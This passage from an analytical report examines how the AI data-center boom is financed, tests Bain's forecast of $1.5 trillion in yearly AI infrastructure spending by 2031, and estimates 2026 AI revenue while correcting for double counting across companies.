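Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had combined free cash flow of $62 billion over the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion, as Chittum reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). The other three companies together still had about $105 billion.

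In the third quarter, Alphabet's free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion. Alphabet attributed this to capex, a European fine and the cost of building up stocks of chips to sell, so the shortfall wasn't all due to its data centers. Meta's capex was $34.9 billion, and *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that its operations brought in $32.8 billion. Over the first nine months of the year, Meta still had $11 billion left. But its forecast implies capex of at least $49 billion in the fourth quarter, and its operating cash would have to rise by half to cover that.

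Meta plans to move some money from its virtual reality division to AI. It expects that division's losses to shrink from $18–19 billion in 2026 to about $15 billion in 2027. The $3–4 billion saved would pay for less than two weeks of Meta's current capex.

Microsoft is in a stronger position. It made $45.9 billion of operating profit in the quarter and paid $10.2 billion to shareholders, and Hood expects free cash flow to stay positive through June 2027. Oracle's free cash flow was negative $5.4 billion in its latest quarter. Since its capex was $28.5 billion, its operations must have brought in about $23 billion, more than its revenue of $19.3 billion. Customers most likely paid in advance for computing they will use later, which would make them another source of finance.

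Meta and Oracle also borrowed $75 billion through bonds and loans in September and October 2025, according to Bank of America figures in IEEE ComSoc's *Gartner* (2025), a post on a professional engineering society's blog. This was more than double their average annual borrowing over the previous decade. Those two months may not be typical, but the amount is larger than Meta's capex for all of 2025.

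Some borrowing stays off the technology company's balance sheet. In October 2025, a venture that Meta set up with the investment firm Blue Owl raised $27 billion of debt for the Louisiana data center, mostly from large bond investors. This is private credit, in which investors lend directly on negotiated terms instead of buying bonds on the open market. IEEE ComSoc reports that the debt cost one percentage point more than ordinary Meta borrowing would have, or about $270 million a year in extra interest. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet, and investors take on some of the risk. The $27 billion may be part of Bank of America's $75 billion, so adding the two could count the same debt twice.

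According to the same article, JPMorgan estimates that AI companies will borrow up to $7 trillion. That is hard to believe for debt alone, because Dina reports that Bain expects new data centers to cost $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion in total by 2030, including what companies pay for with their own cash.

Share sales are a smaller source of money for the large companies so far, although Meta said in October that it would create a new class of stock to help fund its AI work. AI developers rely more on share sales because they have no older business to fund their spending. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public for the first time.

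### One supplier deal, step by step

Suppliers also invest in their own customers. In November 2025, Microsoft, the chip maker Nvidia and Anthropic announced an agreement that works like this:

1. Nvidia invests up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft invests up to $5 billion. Both receive shares.
2. Anthropic promises to buy computing from Microsoft. The original commitment was $30 billion, and the minimum in its October 2026 filing was $44.9 billion.
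3. Microsoft buys Nvidia chips and puts them in data centers. This is capex for Microsoft and revenue for Nvidia.
4. Anthropic rents the computing and sells AI services that run on it. It pays Microsoft from those sales, or from money that investors have given it.

Only the third step is AI infrastructure spending. Adding up all the announced amounts would also count the $15 billion of investment and the $44.9 billion of rent, neither of which is the price of a data center.

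People call deals like this circular because some of Nvidia's $10 billion can return to Nvidia as chip sales. But even if Anthropic spent the whole $15 billion on Microsoft's computing, that would cover only a third of the commitment, or a little over two years of average payments. The other $30 billion has to come from its customers or from new investors.

The deal does concentrate risk. If Anthropic's sales fell short, Microsoft could lose rent at the same time as its shares in Anthropic lost value. It would still own the servers and could rent them to someone else, but probably at a lower price if demand for AI had weakened everywhere. Nvidia would keep the money from chips it had already sold, but it would lose money on its investment and probably sell fewer chips in the future.

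Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI involves more money. If dasTECHNO's $10 billion figure is correct, OpenAI provided about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the third quarter. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, brought in $33.2 billion, so if all of OpenAI's payments were for Azure, OpenAI accounted for 30% of Azure's sales. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI.

### Is the financing fragile?

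Bank of America's analysts warned in late 2025 that the AI boom was "hitting a money wall" because capex was taking up so much of companies' cash. Free cash flow has fallen since then, which supports their warning. In the bank's November 2025 survey, 53% of fund managers thought AI stocks had reached bubble proportions. Rajiv Jain of the investment firm GQG Partners has called deals like Meta's in Louisiana a warning sign, arguing that companies tend to set up separate borrowing vehicles near the end of a boom. His argument is weaker evidence because it relies on a pattern from earlier booms and gives little indication of when this one might end.

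Jassy disagrees. "We can fund this plan," he told analysts in October, calling AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. He expects AWS revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Hood said Microsoft still has more demand than it can supply. Both executives have an interest in reassuring investors, but their companies have large profits outside AI and could cut spending on new projects if demand fell short.

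Investors have reacted differently to the companies' results. Microsoft's shares rose after its October results, while Amazon's fell by about 7%. Meta's rose at first on higher revenue, but Herrera reports that its capex forecast and negative free cash flow then sent them down. Alphabet's fell by almost 13%, their worst day ever, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. According to Chittum, investors worried that AI was taking users from Google Search, where growth had slowed from 17% to 12% in one quarter. Search advertising helps pay for Alphabet's data centers, so if AI draws people away from search, Alphabet would have less advertising revenue to fund them.

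The risk is greatest where a company has fixed obligations and little other income. Writing about Anthropic's filing, Fortune pointed out that the company must pay for billions of dollars of computing, but its customers can leave at any time. Oracle's risk falls between Anthropic's and Microsoft's, because it has an established software business but its quarterly capex is almost one and a half times its revenue. If AI sales disappoint, Microsoft can probably absorb the loss, while Oracle and the AI developers would need continued support from lenders and shareholders.

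## Testing the forecast for 2031

If the AI boom continues, yearly spending on AI infrastructure will probably reach $1.5 trillion before 2031, the year Bain forecasts. Spending has to grow by only about 14% a year to reach that amount by 2031, and several other forecasters expect similar or larger amounts by 2030. The main reason it could take until 2031 is that power, chips and building sites are all in short supply.

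### What Bain publishes and what it leaves out

Bain supports the $1.5 trillion figure with a model of data center construction. Dina reports that the model projects spending of $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion by 2030, for nearly 150 GW of new capacity. The new capacity would almost triple the world's total in five years.

Bain also expects individual sites to keep growing. According to 金融界, the leading data centers are now close to 1 GW, many will approach 2 GW in 2027, and the 9 GW campus is expected by the end of 2030. Bain supports this with Epoch AI's doubling time of 12 to 16 months.

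Bain apparently doesn't publish the calculation it used to get from these numbers to $1.5 trillion. The missing figures include spending in each year before 2031, the split between new sites and upgrades, and how long chips stay in use. It is also unclear how much of the 150 GW is for AI. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the forecast, but they can check whether its parts are consistent with each other.

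### Checking the parts against each other

Dividing $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion by 150 GW gives $33 billion to $43 billion per gigawatt. This is a realistic price, in line with the $40 billion for Meta's Prometheus site. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates $8.2 billion for a 200 MW site, or $41 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a lower typical cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt.

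Bain's range averages $1 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year over five years, so $1.5 trillion in the sixth year looks like a modest increase. The table tests this, starting from the $780 billion that Bain expects the five hyperscalers to spend in 2026. In the first row, spending grows at the rate needed to reach $1.5 trillion in 2031. In the second, it grows at the rate needed to total $6.5 trillion by 2030. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

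| Growth per year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Total, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 780 | 889 | 1,014 | 1,156 | 1,317 | 1,502 | 5,156 |
| 26% | 780 | 983 | 1,238 | 1,560 | 1,966 | 2,477 | 6,527 |

The $1.5 trillion forecast fits the bottom of Bain's range but not the top. If companies spend $6.5 trillion by 2030, yearly spending will pass $1.5 trillion in about 2029.

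The comparison is rough because the $780 billion is five companies' total capex, not worldwide spending on AI infrastructure. The previous section's estimate of $700 billion to $950 billion is a better starting point. From there, spending would have to grow by 10% to 16% a year, so the mismatch makes little difference.

Growth of 14% would be a sharp slowdown. Bain says the five companies' capex will have risen almost fivefold in the three years to 2026, or about 70% a year. Bain's *AI Data Center Forecast* (2026), published in June, said that growth in new construction had begun to stabilize. But the four largest spenders' capex in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier, so any slowdown in construction hasn't yet shown up in their spending.

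Replacing old equipment makes the forecast look even more cautious. IDC expects companies to buy $497 billion of AI servers and storage in 2026. If this equipment lasts five years, replacing it in 2031 at the same prices would leave about $1 trillion of Bain's $1.5 trillion for new capacity, enough for roughly 25 GW at $40 billion per gigawatt. Bain's own model averages 30 GW a year up to 2030, so its forecast implies that companies will build less in 2031 than in the years before, unless they keep their old chips for longer or new capacity becomes cheaper.

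### How fast the largest sites are growing

The best-documented source for the doubling times is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, some of them Epoch AI researchers. The team collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating. Between 2019 and early 2025, the power needs of these 57 systems doubled every 13 months. Their hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year, so they also doubled about every 13 months.

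In March 2025 the leading system was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's xAI, with $7 billion of hardware and a power draw of 300 MW. Pilz and colleagues extended the trends to June 2030 and projected a system with $200 billion of hardware and a power draw of 9 GW. Bain gives the same two numbers for the largest site in 2030, so it very likely took them from this work.

That would explain why Bain's 9 GW site, at $200 billion, costs only $22 billion per gigawatt, well below the $33 billion to $43 billion in Bain's construction model. The $200 billion in the paper covers only hardware. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the building and power equipment for a 200 MW site at $2.6 billion, or $13 billion per gigawatt, which would add about $117 billion at 9 GW. The whole site would then cost about $317 billion, or $35 billion per gigawatt, which is within the model's range. At that price, the cost of the largest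 site would double about every 16 months from Prometheus onward, not every 20 months as Bain's $200 billion implies.

Epoch AI's more recent data show faster growth. Its research page *AI data centers*, which draws on satellite images and building permits, reported in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt.

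Small differences in the doubling time greatly change the size reached by 2030. A 1 GW site at the end of September 2026 has 51 months to grow before the end of 2030. If the record doubles every 16 months, it reaches 9 GW, which is Bain's forecast. Doubling every 12 months would take it to 19 GW, and doubling every 10 months would take it to 34 GW.

A 34 GW site is hard to imagine, since it would use almost a quarter of all the new capacity in Bain's model. Even a 9 GW site would need the output of about nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues say that is more than any existing industrial site uses, and they suggest that companies may train models across several locations instead.

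If companies do that, the record could stop growing so quickly while total spending keeps rising. A 9 GW campus would be only about 6% of the new capacity Bain expects, and Bain thinks a fairly small number of gigawatt-scale sites will be enough for the whole world. The doubling times are good evidence that companies can build very large sites quickly, but weak evidence for any particular worldwide total.

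### Why the estimate tripled in a year

In September 2025, Bain expected that meeting demand in 2030 would require about $500 billion of data center investment a year. The low estimate for AI infrastructure spending in 2026 is already $700 billion.

Part of the revision comes from a larger forecast of capacity growth. Bain's press release *Next phase of data center growth to be more disciplined* (October 2025) forecast that world demand would double to 163 GW by 2030, which implies about 82 GW of growth. The 2026 model has nearly 150 GW of growth, about 1.8 times as much. Since the spending forecast tripled, other changes must have raised it by a further factor of about 1.6. Moving the date from 2030 to 2031 accounts for some of this, because one more year of growth at 14% multiplies spending by 1.14.

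Most of the rest is probably a higher cost per gigawatt. The 2025 edition is unclear about that cost. The report gives 200 GW as the "total" computing requirement by 2030, but Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025), the press release for the same report, calls the 200 GW "incremental". Spending $500 billion a year for five years comes to $2.5 trillion, which is $12.5 billion per gigawatt if all 200 GW is new, or $21 billion if the 200 GW includes the roughly 82 GW that already existed.

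Both results are far below the current cost of a data center with its chips. The lower one is very close to Van Nieuwerburgh's $13 billion for the building and power equipment alone, so the 2025 estimate may have left out most of the computing equipment. If so, part of the tripling reflects a change in definition. But the match could be a coincidence, and the report refers to data centers "with the computing power needed" to meet demand, which suggests that the estimate did include computing equipment.

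### What other forecasters expect

Several other forecasts cover roughly the same period.

Kobie reports that IDC expects AI infrastructure spending to reach $1.2 trillion by 2030. IDC counts only servers and storage, so a figure comparable to Bain's would be higher. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of a site, which would put the total at almost $1.8 trillion in 2030. That is an upper limit, because many of the servers will replace old ones in existing buildings. But IDC's forecast implies growth of about 25% a year from 2026, and one more year at that rate would bring spending on servers and storage alone to $1.5 trillion in 2031.

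*К 2031 году ИИ-индустрия должна приносить $6 трлн ежегодно* (2026), an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews, compares Bain's forecast with one from the research firm Omdia, which expects $1.6 trillion by 2030.

Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, reaches the largest total. He estimates that companies in the United States will complete 183 GW by 2032 and start work on another 118 GW, at a cost of $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032. That averages $1.3 trillion a year, but spending was much lower at the start. Even if all the capex of the five largest companies in 2025 and 2026 went to American data centers, about $9 trillion would remain for 2027–2032, or $1.5 trillion a year in the United States alone.

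His estimate is probably too high, because developers don't finish every project they plan. The spending would also have to average 3.6% of US GDP a year, which Van Nieuwerburgh calculates is more than the country spent at the height of its canal, railroad or highway building. Epoch AI puts investment in AI data centers and their equipment at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom.

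The lowest forecast is from JLL, a real estate company. Its *Data Center Outlook* projects about 100 GW of new capacity between 2026 and 2030, at a cost of up to $3 trillion. That averages at most $600 billion a year, which is less than companies are already spending. JLL's capacity forecast could still be right, but its cost estimate looks out of date.

| Forecaster | Amount | Period | What it covers |
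|---|---|---|---|
| JLL | Up to $3 trillion | 2026–2030, total | Data centers of all kinds |
| Bain | $5–6.5 trillion | To 2030, total | Data centers, nearly 150 GW |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | $10.3 trillion | 2025–2032, total | AI data centers, US only |
| IDC, as reported by Kobie | $1.2 trillion | The year 2030 | AI servers and storage |
| Omdia, as reported by ServerNews | $1.6 trillion | The year 2030 | Infrastructure; exact scope unclear |
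| Dell'Oro | More than $3 trillion | The year 2030 | Data centers of all kinds |
| Bain | $1.5 trillion | The year 2031 | AI infrastructure, including upgrades |

The $1.2 trillion of capex that analysts expect in 2027 also suggests that spending will reach $1.5 trillion before 2031. If AI infrastructure spending is between $700 billion and $950 billion in 2026, it would have to grow by 26% to 46% a year to reach $1.5 trillion in 2028, or by 16% to 29% a year to reach it in 2029. Both ranges are far below recent growth, so either year seems more likely than 2031 unless something slows construction.

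### What could slow construction

Electricity is the most serious limit. In October 2025, Bain reported that connecting a site to the grid could take up to five years, compared with 8 to 24 months to get equipment. A developer that applies in late 2026 and faces the longest delay won't have power until late 2031. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (November 2026) finds that grid limits are delaying projects in the United States and Europe, where companies plan much of the growth.

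Developers have responded by planning their own gas power plants. In Van Nieuwerburgh's 200 MW example, power infrastructure accounts for $0.4 billion of the $8.2 billion total, so doubling its cost would make the site only about 5% more expensive. Leaving $5.6 billion of computing equipment idle while waiting for the grid would be far worse. On-site plants avoid some of that delay, although they also need turbines and permits.

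The International Energy Agency is more cautious than Bain about how much will be built. In its November 2026 outlook, the agency projects that data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). They used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026).

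Consumption of 485 TWh over the 8,760 hours in a year is an average draw of 55 GW, about two thirds of the roughly 82 GW of capacity that Bain's figures imply for 2025. The 515 TWh increase adds an average of 59 GW. If new sites also draw two thirds of their capacity on average, the agency's projection requires just under 90 GW of new data centers by 2030, which is close to JLL's 100 GW and far below Bain's 150 GW.

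At $41 billion per gigawatt, 90 GW would cost about $3.7 trillion, or a little over $700 billion a year. If the agency is right, spending on new capacity would barely grow from its 2026 level, and $1.5 trillion in 2031 would look high. This is the best argument against an early date. But companies pay for a data center before it uses much power, so spending in 2029 and 2030 would affect electricity use mostly after 2030. The projection also assumes that governments keep to their stated policies, and several are trying to speed up grid connections.

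The state of current projects is another warning sign. ServerNews cites research by the investment bank Jefferies, which found that only half of the US capacity planned for 2026 was under construction and that work hadn't started on 80% of the projects due in 2028. The 2028 projects could still finish on time, because Epoch AI finds that the largest sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years, but those due early that year have little time left.

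Chips are scarce too. The International Energy Agency lists shortages of memory and of chip packaging, the step in which manufacturers join processors and memory into one unit. These shortages limit how much computing companies can install, but they don't necessarily reduce spending, because they also raise prices. If computing equipment became 20% more expensive, the cost of a gigawatt would rise from $41 billion to almost $47 billion, and $1.5 trillion would buy 32 GW instead of 37 GW. Bain's spending forecast could therefore be correct even if companies installed less capacity than it predicts.

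Local opposition has grown quickly. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that on November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states. A local ban can stop a project, but the developer can often move to another county or country and wait again for power there. So far the overall effect seems small. *Reports* (Vincent, 2026), an August article on the trade site Data Center Frontier, describes research by three firms that found construction still accelerating despite limits on power, workers and community support.

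A drop in demand for computing could reduce spending more abruptly than any of these limits, because companies with empty data centers would stop ordering new ones, while companies waiting for power or chips still want to spend. In 2025, Bain listed better algorithms and unaffordable costs among the things that could change its forecast, and warned that companies that built too much could be left with unused capacity on a catastrophic scale.

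## Measuring AI revenue today

Customers will probably pay between $115 billion and $165 billion for AI products and services in 2026. That is about an eighth to a quarter of the $700 billion to $950 billion that companies are spending on AI infrastructure that year. The revenue range is wide because the largest cloud companies sell AI together with older products, and because one customer's payment can count as revenue at several companies in turn.

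### One payment, several companies

Suppose a programmer pays $100 a month for an AI coding tool. The company that makes the tool has no AI model of its own, so it pays $60 to a model company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The model company spends $40 of that on renting computing power from a cloud company. The cloud company bought its chips earlier and needs $25 of the rent to recover their cost.

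| Company | Revenue | Paid to the next company | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Model company | $60 | $40 | $20 |
| Cloud company | $40 | — | $40 |
| **Total** | **$200** | | **$100** |

The three companies report $200 of revenue between them, twice what the programmer paid. Adding the chip maker's $25 would bring the total to $225. Subtracting each company's payments to the next one, as in the earlier server example, leaves the $100 that the programmer paid.

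Chip sales belong on the spending side of the comparison. When a cloud company buys chips from Nvidia, the payment is revenue for Nvidia but capex for the buyer, so the spending total already includes it. The cloud company still has to earn that money back from customers. In 2026 the five hyperscalers are buying more than $500 billion of equipment. Adding $500 billion of suppliers' sales to $140 billion of customer revenue would give $640 billion, and AI would seem to have nearly paid for itself. That total would also rise if the hyperscalers ordered chips that nobody needed.

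### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It was OpenAI's first $10 billion quarter, and *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier.

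The table gives revenue in billions of dollars. Anthropic's first-quarter figure is calculated from its nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, reported in AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and OpenAI's is calculated from its 18% growth in the second quarter.

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 1.4 | about 3.5 | about 5 |
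| January–March 2026 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 10.3 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.6 | 6.7 | 18.3 |
| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 10.0 | 27.0 |

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because they come from a securities filing, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that the third-quarter results are unaudited. OpenAI is still private, and the press gets its figures from investor documents and unnamed sources. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, for example, cites one person familiar with the matter.

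Together the two companies took in $27 billion in the quarter, or $108 billion annualized. This is a reasonable floor for AI revenue, because customers also buy AI from many other companies.

OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September, higher than the annualized $40 billion for the quarter as a whole. Both figures can be right if sales rose quickly. With monthly growth of about 27%, OpenAI would have taken in $2.6 billion in July, $3.3 billion in August and $4.2 billion in September. Twelve times the September figure is about $50 billion.

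According to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026), OpenAI adds up its active subscriptions and a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. If so, part of the $50 billion is a forecast, and the figure is not simply a month's sales multiplied by 12. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Fortune, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

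OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November. If it stays there, OpenAI will take in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third, even though its sales will have stopped growing. A slowdown shows up late in quarterly revenue, which is one reason to look at both measures.

The number of subscribers is a rough check on the $50 billion. 虎嗅's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that ChatGPT has 100 million paying users and that advertising brings in $3 billion a year at the current pace. Businesses provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, so consumers provide less than $25 billion. Subtracting the advertising leaves at most $22 billion, or about $18 a month for each paying user if all of them are consumers, which is a believable subscription price.

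### Which loss to use

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the second quarter. The adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) explains. Including it gives the $13.5 billion loss that Landymore reports.

Anthropic's operating loss was much smaller, at $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Nolan reports that the company mainly blamed computing bought under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than under its multi-year contracts. Matching employees' donations to charity added another $2 billion in non-cash costs. Excluding those donations and pay in shares, Anthropic made a profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue.

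Headlines sometimes use Anthropic's net loss instead, which was $23.3 billion for the quarter and $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. About $94 billion of the nine-month loss is an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. The right to those shares became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record the increase as a loss. The charge wasn't a cash payment, so the net loss is a poor guide to whether Anthropic's revenue covers its costs.

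The two companies spent about $41 billion in the quarter to bring in $27 billion of revenue, based on operating losses that include stock-based pay. They covered the difference with investors' money and savings. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, according to Huxiu (虎嗅).

Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, its revenue would have grown by just over 50% instead of 47%. Customers' use of AI can therefore grow faster than the revenue that has to pay for the data centers.

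### How OpenAI's $70 billion became $50 billion

In September 2026, Reuters and other news organizations reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion. On October 8, news emerged that OpenAI had told investors the figure for September was almost $50 billion (The Irish Times, *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication*, 2026).

Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI had raised its earlier figure because investors wanted to compare it with Anthropic's. The $20 billion difference was not a loss of sales. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full (the gross method), while OpenAI normally counts only its own share of certain partner sales (the net method).

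Mills uses the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company. Anthropic keeps about 84% of such a payment. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story, puts the partner's cut at about 16%. If the service costs the model company another $70 to provide, the two methods give these results:

| | Gross | Net |
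|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Partner's cut, counted as an expense | $16 | — |
| Other costs | $70 | $70 |
| Profit | $14 | $14 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 14% | 17% |

The profit is the same under both methods, but the gross method makes the company look larger, with a lower profit margin. US accounting rules allow both. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor whom Mills interviewed, said the choice depends on how the company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service.

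A 16% partner cut can't explain OpenAI's $20 billion gap. Partners would have to sell $125 billion of OpenAI's services a year to keep that much, and OpenAI's gross total was only $70 billion. OpenAI must record much less than 84% of these sales. Partner sales are $25 billion a year if it records 20% of them, or $20 billion if it records none. Reuters reported that OpenAI leaves out sales through partners such as Amazon's and Google's clouds, which supports the lower figure. In either case, OpenAI's revenue excludes about $20 billion a year that customers pay for its models.

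Switching from gross to net revenue affects Anthropic much less. About half of its revenue came through partners in 2025, according to the same story. If that share still holds, counting net would lower its annualized third-quarter revenue by 8%, from $68 billion to about $62 billion, which is still clearly more than OpenAI's net $50 billion. The companies' gross figures are close, at about $68 billion for Anthropic and $70 billion for OpenAI in September, but Anthropic's is an average for the whole quarter, and its September sales were probably higher.

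A second $70 billion figure, reported by 虎嗅, is the minimum annualized revenue OpenAI had expected to reach by the end of 2026. This target almost certainly uses the net method. Steady growth from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would have put annualized revenue at about $63 billion at the end of November. The actual $50 billion is 20% below that, which matches the shortfall of about 20% against OpenAI's internal expectations that Forlini reports.

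Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reports that people took the October correction as an admission that AI companies' business models were weaker than their leaders had suggested. The correction is poor evidence for that, because the customers and their payments were the same under both methods. The lack of growth in October and November is a better reason to doubt OpenAI's sales. OpenAI still deserves criticism for giving investors two such different figures within weeks while it was trying to raise money.

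### The $10 billion that Microsoft and OpenAI both report

Microsoft's accounts contain the largest known case of double counting. The company confirmed in its quarterly filing that it recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI between July and September (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). OpenAI's own revenue was also $10 billion in the same period. Adding the two gives $20 billion, but OpenAI's customers paid only $10 billion.

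OpenAI could owe Microsoft as much as it earned and still pay its staff because it could also draw on investors' money or savings. Its revenue of $10 billion and adjusted loss of $10.9 billion imply costs of nearly $21 billion. Customers covered less than half of those costs, so in effect more than half of what Microsoft recorded from OpenAI came from those other sources. Anyone who counted only cloud companies' sales would mistake this money for customer demand.

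Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-sharing payments, according to Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI still owed a quarter of that, $6 billion, at the end of the year.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the company's AI business at $37 billion annualized at the end of March 2026, the last total Microsoft has published. 界面's *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft didn't update the figure with its July results. By the third quarter, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft alone came to $40 billion annualized.

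An analysis of the filings found that around 70% of Microsoft's AI business depends on OpenAI (Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). Removing 70% from $37 billion leaves about $11 billion from other customers. If OpenAI's share was still 70% in the third quarter, Microsoft's AI business had grown to $57 billion annualized, with $17 billion from other customers. Even the $17 billion may include some double counting, since Microsoft resells OpenAI's models and rents computing to Anthropic.

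Microsoft's total cloud revenue doesn't measure its AI revenue, because much of it comes from email, office software and ordinary computing. That total was $63.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $256 billion annualized, as 杨 (2026) reports in *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报*. Growth rates without dollar amounts are not enough either. According to Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026), Nadella told analysts in October that the number of customers using paid credits for Copilot had grown by more than 75% in a quarter, which could mean a lot of new revenue or very little.

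### Amazon, Google and smaller sellers

Amazon and Google sell computing to AI companies, offer other companies' models through their clouds, and develop their own models. Only part of the revenue from these businesses is new to a count that already includes Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic rents $1 billion of computing from Amazon, it covers part of the rent with customer payments that are already in the count. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic already records the full price as revenue. But if the bank uses Amazon's own model, the sale is new to the count.

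AP reports that Anthropic must pay $70 billion of its spending commitments within 12 months, slightly more than its annualized revenue in the third quarter. Most of its commitments are for computing and infrastructure, so the companies that supply these will report much of the $70 billion as sales, even though none of it will be additional money from AI users.

Amazon and Google have sometimes described their AI sales without giving figures precise enough to add up. In February 2025, Andy Jassy said AI at Amazon's cloud division was bringing in several billion dollars a year and growing at triple-digit percentage rates. Later that year, Alphabet said revenue from products that use its generative AI models had more than tripled, but gave no dollar amount.

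Application companies' revenue overlaps with model companies' revenue, as in the $100 coding tool example. Anysphere, then the owner of the coding tool Cursor, said in November 2025 that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion. Cursor relied heavily on other companies' models and still uses OpenAI's. If an application company pays 60% of its revenue to model companies, and their revenue is already counted, only the remaining 40% should be added to the total.

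Chinese companies that mainly sell models are much smaller. MiniMax had revenue of about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, and Zhipu had about $43 million in 2024, according to their IPO prospectuses. Even if both have grown tenfold, they would add only about 1% to the $108 billion floor. Larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance probably earn more from AI, but they sell it alongside cloud computing, shopping and advertising.

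### From the floor to a full count

The table adds these sales to the two labs' revenue, in billions of dollars a year at the pace of the third quarter.

| What customers pay for | Low | High | Removed to avoid overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's reported sales | 108 | 108 | — |
| OpenAI models sold by partners | 16 | 20 | OpenAI's recorded share |
| Microsoft's other AI sales | 5 | 17 | Payments from OpenAI |
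| Amazon's and Google's own AI sales | 10 | 34 | Rent from model companies |
| Applications and other model companies | 5 | 20 | Fees paid to model companies |
| **Total** | **144** | **199** | |

The low figure for partner sales accounts for OpenAI's third quarter as a whole being a fifth below its September pace. Microsoft's low figure excludes more than half of the $11 billion in March as assumed overlap with other rows, while its high figure uses the full $17 billion. The row for Amazon and Google is based on the assumption that each sells as much AI as Microsoft does to customers other than OpenAI. That assumption could be far off, and the row for smaller companies is closer to a guess. Still, the two labs account for more than half of even the high total, so fairly large errors elsewhere wouldn't change the overall conclusion.

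One of Gartner's figures is far below this estimate and another is far above it. Gartner forecasts $28 billion of spending on generative AI models in all of 2026, but Anthropic alone took in $33.2 billion in nine months, so Gartner must count much of the labs' revenue in other categories, such as software or assistants. Its total for everything except infrastructure and services should include that revenue, but that total is about $606 billion, three to four times the estimate here. Much of the difference is probably spending on existing software that now has AI functions.

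### Revenue and spending in the same year

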